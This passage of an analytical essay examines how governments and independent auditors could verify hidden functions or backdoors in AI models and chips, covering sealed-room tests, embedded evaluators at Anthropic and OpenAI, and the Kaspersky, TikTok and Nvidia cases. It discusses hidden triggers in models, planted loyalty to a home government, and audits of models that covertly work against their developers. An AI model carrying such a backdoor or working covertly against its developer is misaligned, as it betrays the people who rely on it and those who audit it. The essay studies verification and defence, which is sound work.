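The regulator can also use its tests to spy. Harack and colleagues imagine a government that secretly tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the other side's forces. The developer would want someone to review the tests, and the regulator would then want someone to check that reviewer. Experts from neutral states could do some of this, as could public programs that look for tests with an undeclared purpose. Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

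### What a green or red light can tell

A single green or red light carries at most one bit of information. The weights in this example contain about 5.4 trillion bits, so nobody could steal them through the light. But a well-chosen bit can still be valuable, as the camouflage example shows, and repeated inspections reveal more. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million. The developer would therefore want to limit the number of inspections and what they may test for.

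The same limit keeps the regulator from learning much. Suppose the tests flag 60% of models with hidden functions and 5% of clean models. If the regulator initially puts the chance of a hidden function at 5%, a red light raises it only to about 39%. Ordinarily, a person would then check the suspicious answers, as Lamerton and Roger did with the ones their AI judge flagged. Nobody can see the answers in the sealed room, so the regulator can't confirm the finding and the developer can't rebut it.

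The rule for passing must also account for false alarms. If the server runs 10,000 independent tests, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, and shows red after any alarm, a clean model will fail about 63% of the time. Running the same tests on untouched models in the same room would help the two sides set a fair threshold. It would also reveal whether a government had written its tests to fail every model.

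A red light would be more useful if the server also released any working trigger it found. The regulator could type the trigger into the online model and show the result to anyone. A ten-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 156 bits, which is tiny compared with the weights. But a rigged test could use those words to leak some other secret, so the server should first confirm that they change the model's behaviour.

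Harack and colleagues suggest sending in human assessors when automated tests give an unclear result. The assessors could examine whatever the developer agreed to show them and report one bit for each judgement, perhaps with a flag that observers can see from outside. Because a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, the assessors might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies for some years, or in extreme cases live in isolation.

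No one has publicly reported a complete inspection of this kind between rival states. No one has yet proved that a server with advanced chips can satisfy both sides, that the room can keep out a determined intelligence service, or that automated tests can find a hidden function without help from people who see the answers.

### The US–China talks

The talks between the United States and China in late 2026 have not produced any publicly reported terms for verification. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, which say they will use the dialogue to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) does not mention inspections or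 shared equipment.

A government that suspected a backdoor in an imported model might try to raise the issue through the new U.S.-China channel. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting. The American side said that both leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither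 government has explained how this would work. This promise would be one of the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states would have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons.

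## Independent auditors and government decisions

Rival governments don't yet have a secure facility that both sides trust for testing each other's AI models. A regulator that isn't allowed to see a model's weights or a chip's design therefore has to rely on an independent auditor, who examines the product or the developer's records and reports the findings. Even an honest and thorough report may not settle whether a government should buy the product, because governments also worry about what the supplier could do after the audit ends.

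### What an auditor adds

An auditor brings skills that a ministry may lack, and a developer may show an auditor material that it would never give to a foreign state. A developer will deny hiding anything whether or not it is guilty, but an auditor that passes a rigged product could lose its reputation and its other clients when this is discovered. The auditor's findings are therefore more credible than the developer's denial, if the auditor is free to report them.

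This advantage shrinks if the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 60% chance of catching a hidden function. A guilty developer could hire all three and publish only a favourable report. At least one would pass the system 78% of the time, so a published pass would lower a regulator's suspicion only from 5% to about 4%. A single auditor whose report is always published would lower it to 2.1%. A developer can remove this doubt by announcing each audit before it begins and letting the auditor publish the result, whatever it is.

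A foreign regulator also has to ask whose laws the auditor obeys. An American auditor may receive a secret court order, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Choosing an auditor from a neutral country doesn't necessarily help. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines to read customers' messages.

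The regulator would find an audit easier to accept if some of its own experts took part. They could at least tell it whether the report leaves out anything important, although the developer may refuse to admit them.

### Certificates and firmware reviews

Common Criteria is the main international standard for certifying the security of computer products. The developer writes a document stating what the product should protect and against which threats. It then pays a licensed laboratory to check those claims, and a national agency supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. The checks have seven levels of depth, and only levels 4 and above require the laboratory to look at source code.

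More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's certificates. The current agreement, from 2014, requires them to do so only up to level 2, or where a certificate follows requirements the members have written together for that type of product. A member may also refuse a certificate for a system that will hold classified information. China and Russia have not joined, so neither has to accept an American certificate at any level.

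The laboratory also answers a narrower question than the regulator's, because it checks only the protections that the developer listed. It could do its work correctly and still miss a timer in a part of the product that the document leaves out. Even deep evaluations can miss flaws within their scope. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab described an accidental flaw in Infineon security chips that let an attacker with physical access recover secret keys. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

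The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, runs a scheme that suits firmware better. The group launched the scheme, called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), in 2023, partly to save cloud companies from each reviewing the same firmware. The maker hires a security firm from an approved list. The firm gives the maker a full private report and publishes a short one, which describes the scope of the review, any serious flaws that remain and the checksum of the reviewed firmware.

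The checksum is the most useful part for a regulator because it shows whether the audit applies to the firmware on its own devices. The regulator still has to trust the reviewers. The first approved firms were American and British, and the maker keeps the full report, which would show how thoroughly the reviewers searched.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let auditors work in their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

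Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to cut information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls within them. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives customer data, confidential legal advice and model architectures as examples. METR may tell the public about a cut and say whether it thinks the cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information removed.

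METR's first large assessment under close access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic then cut most of the evidence METR found most informative.

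A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. This right is broader than the categories announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August under other terms. But Anthropic allowed METR to publish a disagreement in the review. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. Public disagreements like this make an auditor's agreement with the company more believable.

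The cuts soon led to a dispute with a lawmaker in a friendly state. On 27 November Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused a week later because the missing material could help competitors. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day that a committee could read the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. A government that Anthropic regards as a rival would probably have less chance of seeing the full report.

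#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its publication terms. OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
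- Transluce has six weeks and access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves each member of the team and can request cuts. Transluce may publish nothing about internal models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the uncut findings. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it asked for and did not get.
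- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that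 it expects to deepen the arrangements.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for an ordinary security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers, but the delay would let a developer who had hidden a function remove the evidence and say the auditor was mistaken. The auditor could guard against this by recording the checksum of the weights at the start and keeping a copy where the developer can't alter it.

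#### Whose intentions the auditor checks

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, but a foreign regulator worries about the developer's intentions themselves. These audits were not designed to address that worry. If a company had trained a model to favour its home government, the model would be doing what the company wanted, and an audit for disobedience might find nothing wrong.

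The access would still be useful because Apollo can examine training data, saved checkpoints and records of changes during training, which are some of what an auditor would need to look for a planted loyalty. Somebody would have to request that search, and OpenAI would have to include it in the audit's scope.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support talk of "auditing" AI companies. Companies do not usually make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. For hidden functions, a developer could make the more precise claim that the declared data and recorded steps produced these exact weights. An auditor could check that claim with the methods for verifying training records, but this would not make it any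 easier to check that the model has no hidden functions.

METR's nationality could also be an obstacle. According to its website, METR belongs to a consortium run by NIST and has partnered with UK AISI. It also advises the European AI Office. These links count in its favor in Washington and London, but Chinese officials could object to them, much as American officials would object to a laboratory with ties to Chinese ministries.

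### A regulator that does its own evaluation

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself under the EU's AI Act. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

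The developer therefore no longer selects the auditor or controls the report. A foreign company may still refuse and leave the European market, but it would lose valuable business. A small country with the same law would have much less leverage. The Act allows these evaluations to check compliance or investigate large-scale risks, but it sets no test for hidden functions.

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the developer can keep from outsiders |
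|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The developer, from licensed laboratories | The developer | The full evaluation report |
| S.A.F.E. | The developer, from approved firms | The developer | The full review |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee, but free use of models | Material in the agreed categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | Non-public information and all results on internal models |
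| European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Trade secrets, which the Commission must protect |

### Kaspersky

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky has offered suspicious governments more evidence than most suppliers. In September 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the company's products. A month later Kaspersky promised to open its source code to outsiders. It opened its first "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018 and later added more than ten others. Visitors could read the code, inspect updates and rebuild the software to compare it with the released version. The company also moved much of its customers' data to Switzerland.

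In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. The company had proposed further safeguards, including an independent reviewer for the updates it sent to American users, but the department found them inadequate. Its main reasons would still have applied after a perfect review of the code. Kaspersky is subject to Russian law, and its antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects and needs constant updates. The Russian government could order the company to send a harmful update or withhold a necessary one.

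An independent reviewer would reduce the first danger but could not help if an update never arrived. The reviewer would also have to work very fast, because customers are exposed to new malware until they receive the new detection rules.

Kaspersky objected that the department had based its decision on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns rather than a full evaluation of its products. The objection had some merit, because nobody had published evidence of a backdoor in its code. But a clean evaluation would have covered only the software as it was in 2024, and the department was worried about an order that Moscow might give later.

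The suspicion also had some history behind it. In 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky confirmed that its program had copied such files while collecting suspected malware, but said it had deleted them without sharing them.

In September 2024, as it left the American market, Kaspersky used an update to remove its software from many customers' computers and install another company's antivirus program. It had sent emails about the change, but some customers noticed only when the unfamiliar program appeared. The transfer had an innocent purpose, but it relied on the power that worried the department, which was Kaspersky's ability to change what ran on customers' computers.

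### TikTok

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, tried to reassure the US government by offering a continuous review of the app's source code. A learned recommendation system chooses what TikTok's users see, so the dispute was partly about hidden behaviour in a model. Under a draft agreement that ByteDance submitted in August 2022, the American company Oracle would store American users' data, inspect the code and build the app from it. The US government could have ordered the app to shut down if ByteDance broke the agreement.

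The government did not accept the plan. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. ByteDance challenged the law in court.

The government argued that TikTok's software had two billion lines of code and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 6,000 working years to read them. Automated tools would help, but the code would keep changing during the review.

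The government also thought it could neither trust ByteDance to follow the agreement nor reliably detect violations, and it argued that Chinese law could force the company to cooperate with intelligence agencies. It admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. A federal appeals court still upheld the law in December 2024, holding that the government could act on a well-founded risk without waiting for the harm to happen.

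The Supreme Court also upheld the law in January 2025, but on narrower grounds. It relied on the danger that China could obtain data about Americans, not on the danger of covert manipulation. It gave considerable weight to the government's judgement that the proposed agreement was not enough. The court did not have to decide whether Oracle's reviewers could have found a hidden change in the recommendations.

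A year later, a joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. Investors from outside China hold most of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Oracle is still responsible for securing the software. The settlement therefore kept an outside check on the code and also changed who controls the updates.

### Nvidia in China after the summons

China's decisions on Nvidia chips after the H20 summons did not follow any published technical finding:

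- In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.
- In September the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.
- In November Reuters reported that data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese AI chips.
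- In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue.
- In January 2026 China approved H200 purchases by three of its largest technology companies, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. The Washington Examiner, which repeats the report, describes this as a shift by a government that wanted to meet its need for AI chips while encouraging its own industry.

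The H20 and H200 belong to the same generation of Nvidia processors. If Chinese officials feared that Nvidia had put a shutdown timer into its designs, they had at least as much reason to fear one in the H200. They had no new public evidence that the H200 lacked one.

One explanation is that the security concern had mainly served to protect Chinese chipmakers, and that officials relaxed it when Chinese companies needed better chips. Another is that they were genuinely suspicious but thought the H200 was worth the risk. A buyer should accept a risky product if

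benefit > probability of a hidden function × harm it would do

so the same suspicion can justify refusing a weak chip and buying a strong one. It can also justify keeping a chip out of ministries while letting private companies use it. The reported decisions fit both explanations, and officials may well have had both motives.

### Tracking that everyone knows about

The CAC had cited American plans to track exported chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the bill behind those plans, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips after export. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025. It had not become law by mid-November 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's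 *Media Monitor* (2026).

The strictest option in the bill would make a chip signal its location when it comes online. A trusted server can check that location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a request. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another computer near the server could answer for it.

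Supporters say that export officials have too few staff to follow chips through many companies and countries, a problem that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes. They also point to Google, which already tracks its own AI chips for security, according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to Reuters. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that reliable tracking would make it safer to export more chips, and stresses that the bill lets the maker choose the method. On-site inspection might even be enough. The maker would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere it shouldn't be.

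The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations want proof that the technology works across the world before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can prove that without deploying the technology. The group says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips.

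Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia, which *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026, makes the industry's technical objection look weaker. Foster said that when safeguards came up, Nvidia responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The magazine thought the remark went further than Nvidia's public statements, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling location software "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia may be able to build such software without being able to meet every requirement in the bill.

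A location check required by a public law would make some of a foreign regulator's work harder, even though it is not a hidden function. The chip would have a legitimate reason to contact an outside server, so an inspector could no longer treat every unexplained connection as suspicious. The maker could also later change the software to slow down or stop chips in the wrong place. Publishing the code and the exact message that the chip sends would reduce this worry, as would letting the owner block anything else it sends.

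The bill's opponents can also point to the H20 affair, in which a Chinese regulator used the proposal alone as a reason to summon Nvidia. Supporters can answer that the Chinese government was already trying to replace American chips and would probably have found another reason.

### Judging the supplier's country

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a different approach in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The EU could identify countries that pose a serious cybersecurity risk and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in 18 critical sectors, such as energy and transport. Mobile operators would have to remove these suppliers' equipment from the most important parts of their networks. The proposal still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

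The assessment would include non-technical risks, such as whether a country's laws let its government compel a company to help it. Such concerns decided the Kaspersky case and part of the TikTok case, and they remained after ten years of source-code review at the Huawei centre in Britain.

Rules about a supplier's country directly address the risk from future updates. If a regulator thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a foreign government will force a supplier to send a harmful update, the chance over five years is almost 10%. Such a rule can reduce that risk, while a clean audit of today's product does not change it.

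The rule also gives the supplier almost no way to clear itself. Huawei said that excluding companies because of their country of origin, without factual evidence or technical standards, would violate European principles of fairness and proportionality. An honest company and a dishonest one from the same country could receive the same treatment. The rule would also do little about hidden functions in products from countries the EU trusts, including any that a foreign supplier had planted in a component.

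China could apply the same reasoning to American companies. American law also lets the government demand data and secret assistance, and American intelligence has used a supplier's products against the supplier's customers before, in the case of Crypto AG. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably distrust an American chip even if nobody has found a backdoor in it.

### Security and trade

A security rule that keeps out a foreign product usually helps a domestic one, so a regulator with commercial motives and a regulator with honest fears may make the same decision. The one with honest fears is more likely to want domestic products tested for the same hidden functions, at least where a disloyal employee or a foreign supplier could have planted them. It is also more likely to relax its restrictions when a buyer isolates the foreign product from the internet. A regulator that mainly wants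 to protect domestic companies has little reason to do either.

Another clue is whether the government states a standard of proof. The CAC named none in its notice, so Nvidia could not know whether a dissected chip, readable firmware or an independent audit would have changed anything. A government can keep its exact tests secret and still announce who may carry out an audit, how much access the auditor needs and what kind of result would allow a purchase. If its real objection is to the supplier's home government, it can say so and spare the supplier the expense of opening its source code for a decision that the code won't affect.
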